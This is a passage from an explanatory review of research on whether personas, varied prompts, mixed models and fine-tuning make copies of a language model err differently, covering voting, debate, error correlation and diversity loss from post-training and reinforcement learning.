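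In one example, a small model, Mistral-7B, had to find the probability that two dice total at least 3. Without a persona, it gave the correct answer, 35/36, since only a pair of ones totals less than 3. With a mathematics expert persona, it wrongly counted nine outcomes below 3. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts the model into a mode for following instructions, which interferes with recalling facts. They didn't test this directly, but the models most heavily trained to follow instructions lost the most accuracy.

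Expert personas did better when a language model graded open-ended answers. Scores rose for writing, science and extracting information from text, but fell for coding and slightly for mathematics. Hu and colleagues attribute the gains to better structure and tone rather than new knowledge. Such differences between copies are mostly surface variation.

Hu and colleagues also tested two reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1. Almost any persona improved their scores on reasoning, coding and science, and a persona with relevant expertise helped no more than an unrelated one. The most likely explanation is that the extra text led the models to reason more, whichever persona it described. If so, giving copies of either model different professions would raise all their scores without making their methods differ.

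Other tests also find that personas do little for accuracy. Hu and colleagues cite Zheng and colleagues (2024), who tried 162 roles and found no reliable improvement. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) measured how much personas changed scores on two reasoning benchmarks. The effect was largest in a model with 7 billion weights and close to noise in one with 14 billion. Personas still affected how well the models followed instructions at every size. Larger models may therefore reason in much the same way whatever persona they are given, which would make personas safer to use but less helpful for variety.

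The most recent evidence includes stronger models. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took real requests in which users had given a chatbot a role, such as cardiologist, and compared eight models' answers with and without the role. The figures below are the changes with the role, in percentage points of each scale.

| Model | Expert depth | Correctness in the field | Following exact instructions |
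|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +9.1 | −28.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +1.6 | −29.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +4.5 | −20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.6 | −17.0 |

Assigning a role made most of the models write with more expert depth, even after Ji and colleagues adjusted for length, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no gain. All eight models got worse at following exact instructions, such as a rule against using commas. These losses are more certain than the gains, because a program checked the instructions while a language model judged depth and correctness. The losses could matter to a laboratory, since a copy acting as an expert chemist is of little use if it ignores the limits on an experiment.

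These tests report averages, so none of them shows whether personas make different errors. If Hu and colleagues' short expert persona failed on every question that the plain prompt failed on, only 71.6% of questions would be answered correctly by at least one of the two. If their errors were independent, that figure would be 91%.

There is some indirect evidence that a persona changes which questions a model gets wrong. Ji and colleagues cite a method that answers each question once with a persona and once without, then chooses between the two answers. It improved reasoning accuracy, so the persona answer must have been right on some questions where the plain one was wrong. But a second plain answer with a different seed would also be right on some of those questions, so the persona has to correct more of them than a new seed would.

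### Backstories and value profiles

Adding detail to personas has had mixed results so far when used alone, although longer personas might be expected to produce individuals where short ones produce stereotypes. Hu and colleagues' longest personas improved style the most but also reduced factual accuracy the most. Xiao and colleagues' 26 attributes were not enough to produce a population like the human one.

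The kind of detail in a persona seems to matter more than the amount. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) turned real people's World Values Survey answers on subjects such as religion, authority and family into written descriptions of each person's values. They then had models answer other survey questions as those people. For most models and countries, the average answers were closer to the true national averages than with personas based on age, gender and education. The improvement was largest for countries such as Ghana, which Abels and colleagues consider underrepresented in training data.

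This success fits the earlier argument about information, because a value profile, unlike a description of an invented orchid grower, gives the model something that its weights don't contain.

Even with value profiles, the models' answers were much less varied than people's. Abels and colleagues corrected this afterwards by adjusting the probabilities:

$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T}\,e^{\beta r_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the model's probability for answer $k$, and $r_k$ is that answer's number on the scale. A higher $T$ spreads the probabilities out, as temperature does, while $\beta$ keeps the average answer the same. They chose $T$ by comparing the model with people on the other questions. The corrected answers were about as varied as people's, but the method needs a fixed list of answers and human data to match. It only adjusts the probabilities of listed answers, such as how likely a Ghanaian is to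 choose 7 out of 10, so it can't produce new ones, such as another compound for a list of electrolytes.

Models can also invent their own personas. In *Beyond the Hivemind*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) told five small models to make up a random person and then answer an open-ended question as that person. Without personas, the average similarity between a model's answers was above 0.8. The researchers also tested a sampling method that filters out unlikely words at a temperature of 1, then draws from the remaining words at a temperature of 4 or more. Personas alone and the sampling method alone each left the similarity at 0.7 or higher, but using both lowered it to about 0.65.

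A similarity of 0.65 is slightly below what Schaeffer and colleagues found for typical answers with different ideas. This looks promising, but Fu and colleagues didn't count ideas, and less coherent text would also lower the score. Their judge rated coherence at about 7 out of 10 at the highest temperatures. They also found that the descriptions of the invented people varied much more than the answers the models gave as those people.

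Small changes in how a prompt conveys a persona can also alter the results. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) told seven models about a user's age, gender or ethnicity in six ways, including through a name, a direct statement and an earlier conversation. The answers were strongly correlated across the six methods, but the differences between groups changed enough to alter conclusions about bias. Although these personas described the user rather than the model, the finding is a reason for caution about any result that depends on one way of writing a persona.

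### Different people and different solutions

Much of this research tests whether copies can resemble a human population, which is a different goal from finding different solutions. Suppose 90% of chemists favour sulphides and nearly all of them overlook the same class of polymers. A hundred copies that imitated chemists perfectly would do the same. A hundred copies playing absurd caricatures, each devoted to a different material, would fail every test of realism but might search much better.

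Realism scores are therefore weak evidence for or against using personas in research. Moon and colleagues counted kinds of idea, which is closer to what a laboratory needs. But nobody can check whether a use for a tin can is correct, and having many kinds of use doesn't solve a problem.

*Rewarding the Rare* (2026) describes a more suitable measure, although it wasn't designed for personas. Its researchers took 20 competition mathematics problems and collected several human solutions to each, typically three to five. They merged solutions that shared the same main idea, then counted how many of the remaining methods a model found in 32 attempts. Two solutions that differ only in wording or algebra count once, so surface variation doesn't raise the score. (The measure can't give credit for a method that no person has written down.)

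The same measure could test personas directly. One group of 32 copies would get the plain problem, a second would get 32 different personas, and a third would get short instructions about what to try, such as looking for a symmetry or working backwards from the answer. If the personas beat the plain prompt but not the instructions, an operator could leave out the biography and tell each copy which method to use. Moon and colleagues' task-specific personas found more kinds of use than the evolved ones, which hints that this might happen.

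## Experiments on voting and debate among copies

Researchers can use questions with right answers to test whether personas change the mistakes that copies make. If personas do, a majority vote among copies with different personas should correct more mistakes than a vote among plain copies. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, using seven benchmarks covering mathematics, science, logic, medicine, common misconceptions and common sense. They used three small open-weight models, Qwen-2.5, Llama-3.1 and Mistral, each with 7 or 8 billion weights.

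Their groups had 2, 4, 8, 12 or 16 members and came in four kinds. Some were copies of one model with the same default prompt, and others were copies of one model with different personas, such as an expert mathematician and a careful logician. The rest mixed the three models, either with or without personas. The table shows the best average accuracy each kind of group reached at any size. The figures for one-model groups are averages over the three models.

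| Group | Voting | Debate | Voters needed to match 16 plain copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no personas | 65.5% | 65.5% | 16 |
| One model, personas | 66.0% | 66.1% | 8 |
| Three models, no personas | 71.5% | 71.3% | 4 |
| Three models, personas | 76.9% | 77.4% | 2 |

Personas alone raised the best voting score by only half a point. Eight copies with personas matched sixteen plain ones, but plain groups gained so little from extra members that a lead of a tenth of a point was enough to do this.

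Yang and colleagues also report that personas raised average voting accuracy by 4.4 to 8.6 points. Those gains come from groups that already mixed the three models, so they say little about copies of one model. (They are also somewhat too high. The averages printed for the larger groups with personas exceed the mean of the seven results they summarise, by up to 2.8 points. Averaging those results again gives gains of 4.4 to 6.1 points.)

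### Counting channels with K*

Yang and colleagues explain their results in terms of how many distinct channels of evidence the copies supply. Two copies that reason in nearly the same way supply only one. They estimate the number of channels with a score called K*, which can be computed from the copies' texts without the right answers.

To calculate it, software turns each copy's reasoning into an embedding and puts the similarity of every pair into a square grid. Dividing the grid by the number of copies and taking its eigenvalues gives a set of shares $\lambda_j$ that sum to 1. Each one measures how much of the group's text lies along one independent direction. The score is then:

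$$K^* = 2^{-\sum_j \lambda_j \log_2 \lambda_j}$$

For two copies whose texts have similarity $s$, the shares are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. K* is 1 when the texts are identical (shares of 1 and 0), 1.22 when their similarity is 0.9 (shares of 0.95 and 0.05), and 2 when they are unrelated (shares of 0.5 each).

These are the results for voting on ARC, a benchmark of school science questions:

| Group | K* | Accuracy |
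|---|---|---|
| One model, no personas | 1.20 | 81.3% |
| One model, personas | 1.35 | 81.5% |
| Three models, no personas | 1.25 | 83.8% |
| Three models, personas | 1.52 | 87.5% |

Personas raised K* about three times as much as mixing models did, but raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, compared with 2.5 for mixing models. When the groups debated, personas raised K* by a similar amount and accuracy fell by 0.7 points. So personas made the copies' texts more varied without making their votes much more useful. A copy playing a careful logician presumably writes like one, which changes the embedding even if the answer stays the same.

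Yang and colleagues suggest that only some kinds of variety help. They calculated K* separately for the copies that answered correctly and for those that didn't. Group size and type explained 6% of the variation in accuracy. Adding overall K* raised this to 21%, and using K* for the correct copies instead raised it to 39%. They conclude that a group does well when its members reach the right answer in different ways.

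Part of this relationship is built into the measure, though. K* can't exceed the number of texts it is calculated from, so a group with one correct copy always scores 1, while a group with ten can score much higher. An operator also can't calculate this version without already knowing the right answers.

### Why personas helped mixed groups more

Personas alone added 0.5 points to the best voting score, and mixing models alone added 6.0. Together they added 11.4, well over the sum.

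Majority voting can produce this pattern because a small change in accuracy alters the result only when the vote is close. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question, copies of one model are right 90% of the time and copies of two other models are right 25% of the time. In a large mixed group with equal numbers of each, about 47% are right, so the majority is wrong. If personas raise the two weaker models to 40%, most copies of each are still wrong, but about 57% of the mixed group is now right, so the group's vote is right. Yang and colleagues didn't test whether this happened.

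On formal logic, the only benchmark for which Yang and colleagues report each model separately, personas helped one-model and mixed groups about equally, adding about 6 points to the votes of each when averaged over the five group sizes. The extra benefit in mixed groups must therefore come from other benchmarks, probably the two on common sense, where personas added up to 11 and 15 points to mixed votes. In one-model groups, personas added only about half a point on average across all seven benchmarks, so the average score on the other six must have stayed the same or fallen slightly.

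On logic, personas raised the scores of votes among copies of Qwen or Llama by as much as 12 points, but never by more than 5 for Mistral. The personas may have made each copy better at logic without making the copies' errors differ.

A test with GPT-5 mini shows that such gains can be misleading. Two copies with the plain prompt got 0% of the logic questions right, and sixteen got 6%. With personas, the scores were 36% and 49%. The questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. A score of zero suggests that something went wrong with the plain prompt, perhaps in how the model formatted its answers, and that the persona prompts happened to fix it. The gains for GPT-4.1 mini were more believable, at 9 points with two copies and 4 points with sixteen. Giving every copy the same persona would help show how much of the gain came from the new prompt and how much from the variety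 of personas.

The overall figures also make mixing look better than it is, because they compare a mixed group with the average of the three models. A mixed vote could beat that average just by following the strongest model. On formal logic, Yang and colleagues compared mixed groups with the best single model, using personas in both, and the mixed groups led by up to 14 points in debate. But Qwen and Llama did much worse in debates than in votes, so the best single model was easier to beat. In voting, mixed groups scored between 1.6 points below the best single model and 4.0 points above it, a lead of five questions out of 126.

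### Other votes among copies with different prompts

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a more direct sign that personas can change a copy's errors. It had groups of five copies of Qwen2.5-7B vote with and without personas. The personas included a doctor, a psychologist and a programmer for medical questions, and a mathematician, a lawyer and an economist for grade-school mathematics.

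| Test | Average copy | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, no personas | 78.7% | 79.4% |
| Medicine, personas | 78.9% | 82.4% |
| Mathematics, no personas | 87.1% | 94.0% |
| Mathematics, personas | 80.5% | 93.7% |

On medical questions, giving the copies personas barely changed their average accuracy but raised the accuracy of their vote by 3 points, as one would expect if the copies now failed on different questions from one another. In mathematics, average accuracy fell by more than 6 points, but the vote's accuracy fell by only 0.3. The copies' errors may have overlapped less there too, or the group may just have outvoted one or two copies with bad personas.

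The three-point gain on medical questions is encouraging but small. It amounts to about eight questions, and a second run might not reproduce it. Choi and colleagues also took their personas from earlier work that had used an algorithm to select helpful ones, so an operator who makes up five professions as personas may not do as well.

In *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction*, Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026) gave copies of a model 31 different personas. Each copy read a story and decided which of two other stories resembled it more. Eighteen of the personas were practitioners, such as a postcolonial critic, and most of these had an explicit way of reading. The other thirteen were lay people, including a taxi driver and a pirate. On 200 practice examples, voting across the personas scored about 5 points higher than a single persona with Qwen3-14B,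 and 3 to 4 points higher with two other models. But voting might have helped as much with 31 copies that had no personas and differed only in their random seeds.

Comparing the two types of persona is more informative. Two personas' errors correlated at 0.39 among practitioners and 0.46 among lay people. By the earlier formula, thirteen practitioners are worth 2.3 independent voters and thirteen lay people are worth 2.0. So describing a method in the prompt seems to make copies differ somewhat more than describing an everyday character. But when thirteen of each type voted, using all three models, the practitioners scored 75.8% and the lay people 75.3%, a difference of only one example.

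Some personas clearly changed what the copies focused on. The feminist critic and the gender analyst were among the three least accurate personas. Answers that mentioned "gender roles" matched the answer key 42% of the time, compared with 66% for the rest. Upravitelev and colleagues point out that these answers may be valid readings that the key leaves out. On questions of interpretation, scoring against a key can therefore count a real difference in approach as an error.

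In a search for the best team, eight personas chosen for their results on the practice examples scored 82.0% on those examples but only 70.5% on 400 new ones. A vote of all the personas scored 70.3% on the new examples. An operator who picks personas by their past scores should check the choice on new examples.

Operators can also tell each copy which method to use instead of giving it a persona. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tried this with eight copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems. Some copies kept the original prompt, while others were told to start with small cases, work backwards or identify the type of problem first.

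| Prompts given to the eight copies | Problems solved by vote |
|---|---|
| All original | 39.3 (average of 21 runs) |
| Five original, one of each alternative | 40 |
| Three original, five alternatives | 40 |
| Two of each | 38 |
| All small cases | 37 |
| All working backwards | 39 |
| All identifying the type | 36 |

The data don't show that more varied prompts make the vote worse, as Nitarach concludes. The typical spread between runs with the original prompt was 1.7 problems, and each mixture ran only once, so all three results are within ordinary noise. The even mixture scored 38, and groups using only one of its four prompts averaged 37.8, so there is no sign that combining methods helped the vote, though a benefit of one or two problems would have been hard to see.

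Nitarach's explanation is that sampling at a temperature of 1 already makes the copies' errors independent, which leaves nothing for the prompts to improve. The evidence for this is a set of correlations at or below zero, but these are an artefact of the formula. If $v$ of $N$ copies solve a problem, and $\hat p = v/N$, the formula gives:

$$\hat\rho = \frac{\dfrac{v(v-1)}{N(N-1)} - \hat p^{\,2}}{\hat p(1-\hat p)} = -\frac{1}{N-1}$$

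The number of correct copies cancels out, so with eight copies the estimate is always −0.14, however closely their errors are related. Detecting shared errors would require comparing copies across many problems, including those that all copies solve or all miss.

Results from the same competition suggest that voting loses some correct answers that the copies find. The best vote solved 42 problems, but at least one of 20 attempts was right on about 45.5 problems, and at least one of 100 attempts on about 49. The mixed prompts may have helped the copies find rare correct answers, but Nitarach scored those prompts only by vote, which could have hidden this benefit.

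### Debate compared with voting

In a debate, copies read one another's answers and can change their own before the final vote. A copy with an unusual insight can persuade the others, but mistakes can also spread. Choi and colleagues compared several debate formats with a simple vote among five copies. The table shows averages over seven benchmarks.

| Model | One copy | Best debate format | Vote without debate |
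|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

The simple vote won even against whichever debate format did best. With a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, the vote and the best debates performed almost equally on the two benchmarks tested. This agrees with the earlier finding that debate had no advantage over voting at the same budget.

Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model that works like drawing balls from an urn. Suppose a copy's urn holds three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one. The copy answers by drawing a ball, so it is right 60% of the time, and each answer it reads from another copy adds a ball of that kind. If the other copies are also right 60% of the time, the expected share of right balls after reading one answer is:

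$$0.6 \times \tfrac{4}{6} + 0.4 \times \tfrac{3}{6} = 0.6$$

A single debate can move towards the right answer or away from it, but the average across debates stays the same, a property that defines what mathematicians call a martingale. In the experiments, the copies' average accuracy did stay roughly level from round to round.

The weak point in this argument is its assumption that the copies only count answers and never judge the reasons for them. A proof can be much easier to check than to find, so a copy that recognises a good argument should move towards the truth on average. When Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop copies from abandoning right answers, accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50% to 68%. They also tried a method that doesn't need the key, in which copies keep any answer that matched the previous majority. This raised average debate accuracy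 to about 76%, still slightly below the simple vote.

Debate sometimes lowered accuracy. On arithmetic, one copy of Qwen2.5-7B was right 81% of the time, and a vote among copies was right 99% of the time. After five rounds in which every copy read every other copy's answer, the group scored 67%. Independent mistakes are easy to outvote, but debate can spread a mistake to other copies before they vote. The urn model allows for this loss of independence, but it doesn't explain why the group did worse than a single copy.

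On the medical questions, the best debate with personas scored 84.2%, compared with 81.6% for the best debate without them and 82.4% for a vote with personas. This suggests that copies may have more to learn from each other when their prompts differ, but the best debate beat the vote by only about five questions. In mathematics, every debate with personas did worse than the vote, some by more than 30 points.

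In *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains*, Borchers, Shahrokhian and colleagues tested how temperature and personas affect copies of a model working together to label passages from mathematics tutoring sessions, for example as encouragement or instruction. Two copies labelled each passage and discussed any disagreement, and a third decided if they couldn't agree. Across six models, higher temperatures made immediate agreement less likely. Giving the two copies different personas, such as one bold and one empathetic, did the same in four of the models. Neither reliably made the final labels more accurate. The difference between the group and a single copy was statistically significant in 70 of 432 comparisons, and the single copy was better in 65 of those 70.

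Accuracy was a crude measure here because most labels apply to few passages. The frequencies that Borchers and colleagues report imply that a coder who never applied any label would agree with the human coders on about 92% of decisions, while the best model agreed on 90%. The copies also seldom gave reasons, doing so only about 80 times in a sample of 900 turns from one model's successful discussions. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how easily copies give way to each other than of whether they can learn from good arguments.

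*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) tested whether three copies of a stronger model, GPT-5.5, could decide if a text supported a claim. One copy was a sceptic looking for contradictions, one was an advocate who accepted paraphrases and direct inferences, and one was a domain expert who checked names and quantities. Depending on the dataset, the correlation between two roles' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.98, and at 0.98 the second copy's vote adds almost nothing to the first's.

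The roles seem to have worked mainly by changing how much support a copy demanded. The panel leaned towards "unsupported" when the sceptic spoke first and towards "supported" when the advocate did. Assigning roles can correct a panel that is too strict or too lenient, but it doesn't help if every copy overlooks the same sentence. The second round of debate added little to the first.

Ji then had a language model rewrite the role prompts to see if better wording would help. With the best rewrite, a new prompt for the sceptic, the panel got a net seven more of 120 new examples right, and six more in a repeat of the test. But it still got 49 of the 120 wrong with every wording tried.

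### Resampling one strong model

If a persona makes a copy less accurate, that can hurt the vote more than the added variety helps. Researchers have argued about the same trade-off in groups of different models. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had several models answer a request and further models read all the answers and write improved ones. Their system of open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with reference answers. GPT-4 Omni, a leading model at the time, scored 57.5%.

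Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, asked whether the different models were needed. They took six answers from the strongest of six models and had another model combine them. This scored 65.7%, while a two-layer version with one answer from each model scored 59.1%. The strongest model scored 53.1% alone and the other five scored between 25% and 44%, so the mixed version had to work with a lot of weaker answers. (Its rival's lead over the 65.1% that Wang and colleagues had reported is much smaller.)

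Li and colleagues compared more than 70 combinations of models and temperatures on each of three benchmarks. An increase of one standard deviation in the answers' average accuracy was associated with a gain of 2.6 to 4.7 points in the final result, while an increase of one standard deviation in their variety was associated with a gain of 1.4 to 2.8 points. Variety therefore helped when it reduced accuracy only slightly.

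Even mixing two equally good models had inconsistent effects. On MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B both scored about 66% alone. Combining three answers from each gave 70.7%, between the 69.0% for six Qwen answers and the 71.3% for six Llama answers. In another test, Li and colleagues added a second model to a combination of 30 Qwen answers. Adding Llama raised accuracy by about 2 points, while adding a model 5 points weaker than Qwen lowered it by more than 1.5.

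In the earlier example of a shared misconception, five copies that were each right about 78% of the time scored 82.6% by voting. Five fully independent voters could match that score if each was right only about 69% of the time. Personas could therefore make each copy up to 9 points less accurate without lowering the group's score, but only if they removed all correlation between the copies' errors, and no persona experiment has come close to that.

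### How often different models fail together

Even entirely different models are far from independent, so a group of them is a more realistic comparison for personas than a group of independent voters. The nine models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* had an average error correlation of 0.39. At that correlation, any number of judges is worth at most about 2.6 independent votes. The last four judges together added only 0.22 of a vote. The best single judge beat the whole panel on two of the three datasets, by 6.5 and 2.5 points, and was 0.2 points behind on the third.

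The practitioner personas also had an error correlation of 0.39. But correlations depend on the questions, and judging stories is a very different task, so the equal figures don't mean that personas reduce shared errors as well as changing the model does. When Yang and colleagues tested both methods on the same questions, mixing models helped far more.

Different models also often choose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was about 6 points less accurate than the best single model, which scored 90.5%.

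Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for ways to predict which models would fail independently. They collected answers to open-ended requests from 38 models and compared every pair of models by embedding similarity and by how much smaller the files of their answers became when compressed together rather than separately. The the compression score, adjusted for the length of the answers and the characters used, shows how far two models share patterns in the order of their text. They then checked how often each pair gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks.

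Pairs of models with less shared structure gave the same wrong answer somewhat less often, even when the models were equally capable and their answers equally close in meaning. But among pairs with the same amount of shared structure, those whose answers differed more in meaning were no more likely to fail independently. This agrees with the results on ARC, where personas raised K* but did little to improve accuracy.

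The compression score could also help to choose a team. When Tieman and Markou used it to select groups of five models, majority votes gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable groups. They chose from 38 models from 20 providers, and a laboratory choosing among personas for a single model would probably have less variety.

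## Experiments on fine-tuning and training seeds

Fine-tuning changes how a copy responds to everything it reads. A copy fine-tuned on polymer research favours polymers without being told to, whereas an instruction in the prompt is only one part of the context and may have little effect after a hundred pages of test results. The copy may also learn new facts from fine-tuning, but the operator has to store a separate set of weights for each fine-tuned copy.

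Separately fine-tuned copies still start from the same model. For most operators, this is an assistant or reasoning model that its developer has already post-trained, so how much the copies can differ depends partly on how much variety that post-training has left.

### What post-training removes

Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that training on human feedback made a model's answers more alike, both for a single prompt and across different prompts, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) compared simulated populations with real people on two subjects. Models trained on human or AI feedback generally showed less variety of concepts than models fine-tuned only to follow instructions, and no model matched people.

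Base models also do better than aligned models at tasks that call for unpredictability. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested both kinds on generating random numbers, playing games such as rock-paper-scissors, and creative writing. The aligned models picked 7 too often, became almost fully predictable in some game positions, and wrote pleasant rather than original text.

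To find out which stage of post-training causes the loss of variety, Karouzos and colleagues used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers release the weights after every stage. They tested versions with 7 billion weights. The Think and Instruct versions learn first from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally from reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero version goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured variety as the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

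| Version | Example answers | Better and worse pairs | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think's training examples came from only two other models, which probably explains its steep early loss of variety. Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources. Instruct's training started from the weights Think had after its first stage, and Instruct regained a median of 40% of the variety Think had lost in that stage. So further training on broader data can restore some variety.

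On a story-writing task, Think's stories varied less in meaning than the base model's (a score of 0.20, down from 0.54) but more in wording (0.80, up from 0.23). An operator who skimmed a hundred of Think's stories might not notice how similar they were.

Some of the loss of diversity is harmless, because a model that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer different wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 57% to 64% of the loss remained in mathematics, but less than 10% on one programming benchmark. On grade-school mathematics, a vote among 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24% and Think's by only 0.4%. But Think was right 93% of the time on a single attempt and the base model 56%, so a laboratory would still do better with Think.

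Karouzos and colleagues conclude that operators can't undo the loss of variety without retraining, mainly because making Think answer without its usual reasoning didn't restore it. This conclusion is too strong, because verbalized sampling, which changes only the prompt, recovered a good part of the lost variety in poems. They also compared only final answers, so the model may have reached similar answers by different routes.

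Post-training can also turn a small difference in reward into a near-certain choice. By the earlier formula, it multiplies the base model's probability of each answer by $e^{R/\beta}$. Suppose a base model is equally likely to recommend a sulphide and a polymer, and the reward is 1.0 for the sulphide and 0.9 for the polymer. If $\beta$ is 0.02, the odds in favour of the sulphide become $e^5$, or about 148 to 1, so the assistant recommends it 99% of the time.

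Fine-tuning can make a model's preference harder to reverse with a prompt. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) fine-tuned three models on everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers. In each run, the training favoured one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, which the training had left out. As training continued, the models also became worse at answering from the opposite side when explicitly told to.

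The models mostly failed to recognise which answer matched the other view, rather than recognising it and refusing to give it. Further fine-tuning on recognition questions alone restored much of the lost ability. Because the training was deliberately one-sided, the experiment doesn't show how much commercial assistants have lost. But it suggests a risk in specialising copies too heavily. For example, a copy trained to favour polymers might judge a sulphide specialist's proposal poorly.

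### Whether reinforcement learning narrows the range of solvable problems

Companies train models for mathematics and programming with a form of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This clearly improves a single copy, but researchers disagree about whether it also reduces the number of problems that a large group of copies can solve.

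Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, counting how many problems each solved at least once in a given number of attempts. The trained models solved more problems when given only a few attempts, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones.

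*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) replies that a base model given many attempts sometimes reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning. When another model checked the reasoning as well as the answers, much of the base model's apparent advantage disappeared. But Yue and colleagues had checked some reasoning by hand and found that their base model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 hardest grade-school problems it solved. Lucky answers therefore can't explain all of the base model's advantage, at least on easier problems.

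A more serious objection is that many of the reported reversals may be noise. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) re-tested nine public models at the usual limits on answer length. Only one showed a statistically supported reversal, and that narrow result didn't survive a correction for testing nine models. The length limits also distorted the comparison. An 8,000-token limit cut off 31% of one base model's answers, but only 12% of its trained version's.

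Yang then gave four trained models 1,060 new competition problems, with 128 attempts at each and a limit of about 32,000 tokens. Two models with 1.5 billion weights began to fall behind their base model somewhere between about 10 and 60 attempts. Yang found no good evidence that two models with 7 billion weights fell behind. If a laboratory runs a hundred copies of a model, reinforcement learning might therefore slightly narrow the range of problems they can solve when the model is very small, but not when it is somewhat larger.

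The losses Yang found came from a small share of problems. The base model solved two of the competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, one model solved the first in 105 of 128 attempts and the second in none. On 2% to 3% of the problems the base model could solve, training had locked the model onto a single wrong answer. It usually still failed when given part of a correct solution to start from. On such a problem, a hundred copies of the model would all give the same wrong answer, like the copies with a shared misconception in the earlier voting example.

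Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute this collapse to the choice of training problems. If a model's true success rate on a problem is one in eight, it will almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts. More training on that problem can't increase the number of problems the model is able to solve, but it still reduces the variety of its solutions. In one run, extending training from 5 to 20 passes through the data raised success on a single attempt from 37.3% to 37.7%, while success over 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

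Chen and colleagues also found problems that the base model never solved in 256 attempts but that became solvable during training. These may not be entirely new abilities, because a model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt still has a 77% chance of failing all 256. A better test was to train only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts. On difficult benchmarks, this raised the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts above the base model's.

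Other evidence suggests that the effect depends on the task and the training:

- *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* looked at 29 grade-school problems that a model got right only after reinforcement learning. In this 2026 study, the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.
- *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* tested a model that could search for documents. The 2026 experiment found that reinforcement learning added solvable problems when one search depended on the result of another, but not on problems that needed only reasoning.
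- *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* combined reinforcement learning with a teacher's guidance on the hardest problems. This 2026 method improved success over 256 attempts in models from three families.

Learning from a stronger model can also extend the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning beat its base model at every number of attempts. This is compatible with Olmo's large loss of variety when it learned from two other models, because a model can learn to solve more problems while its answers to each one become more alike.

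### Fine-tuning copies on their own exchanges

Companies usually post-train one model for everybody, but an operator can fine-tune copies specifically to be different. Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Finetuning*, did this with copies that learned from their own debates:

1. Three copies of a model answer 500 questions separately.
2. Each copy reads a summary of the others' answers and writes a new one. The majority answer after this round serves as the correct answer, so the method needs no answer key.
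3. The operator makes three "generators", training each on one copy's first answers that match the majority.
4. The operator also makes three "critics", training each on one copy's exchanges that ended at the majority answer. Some of these began with a different answer, so the critic sees examples of corrections.
5. On a new question, the generators answer first, the critics revise the answers, and the group votes. The operator can repeat the whole process with the new models.

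The table gives accuracy on competition mathematics after one round of training. In the "one shared fine-tune" column, all the debaters were copies of a single fine-tuned model.

| Model | One copy | Debate, no fine-tuning | One shared fine-tune | Separate generators only | Separate generators and critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8% | 55.7% | 56.8% | 50.8% | 60.6% |
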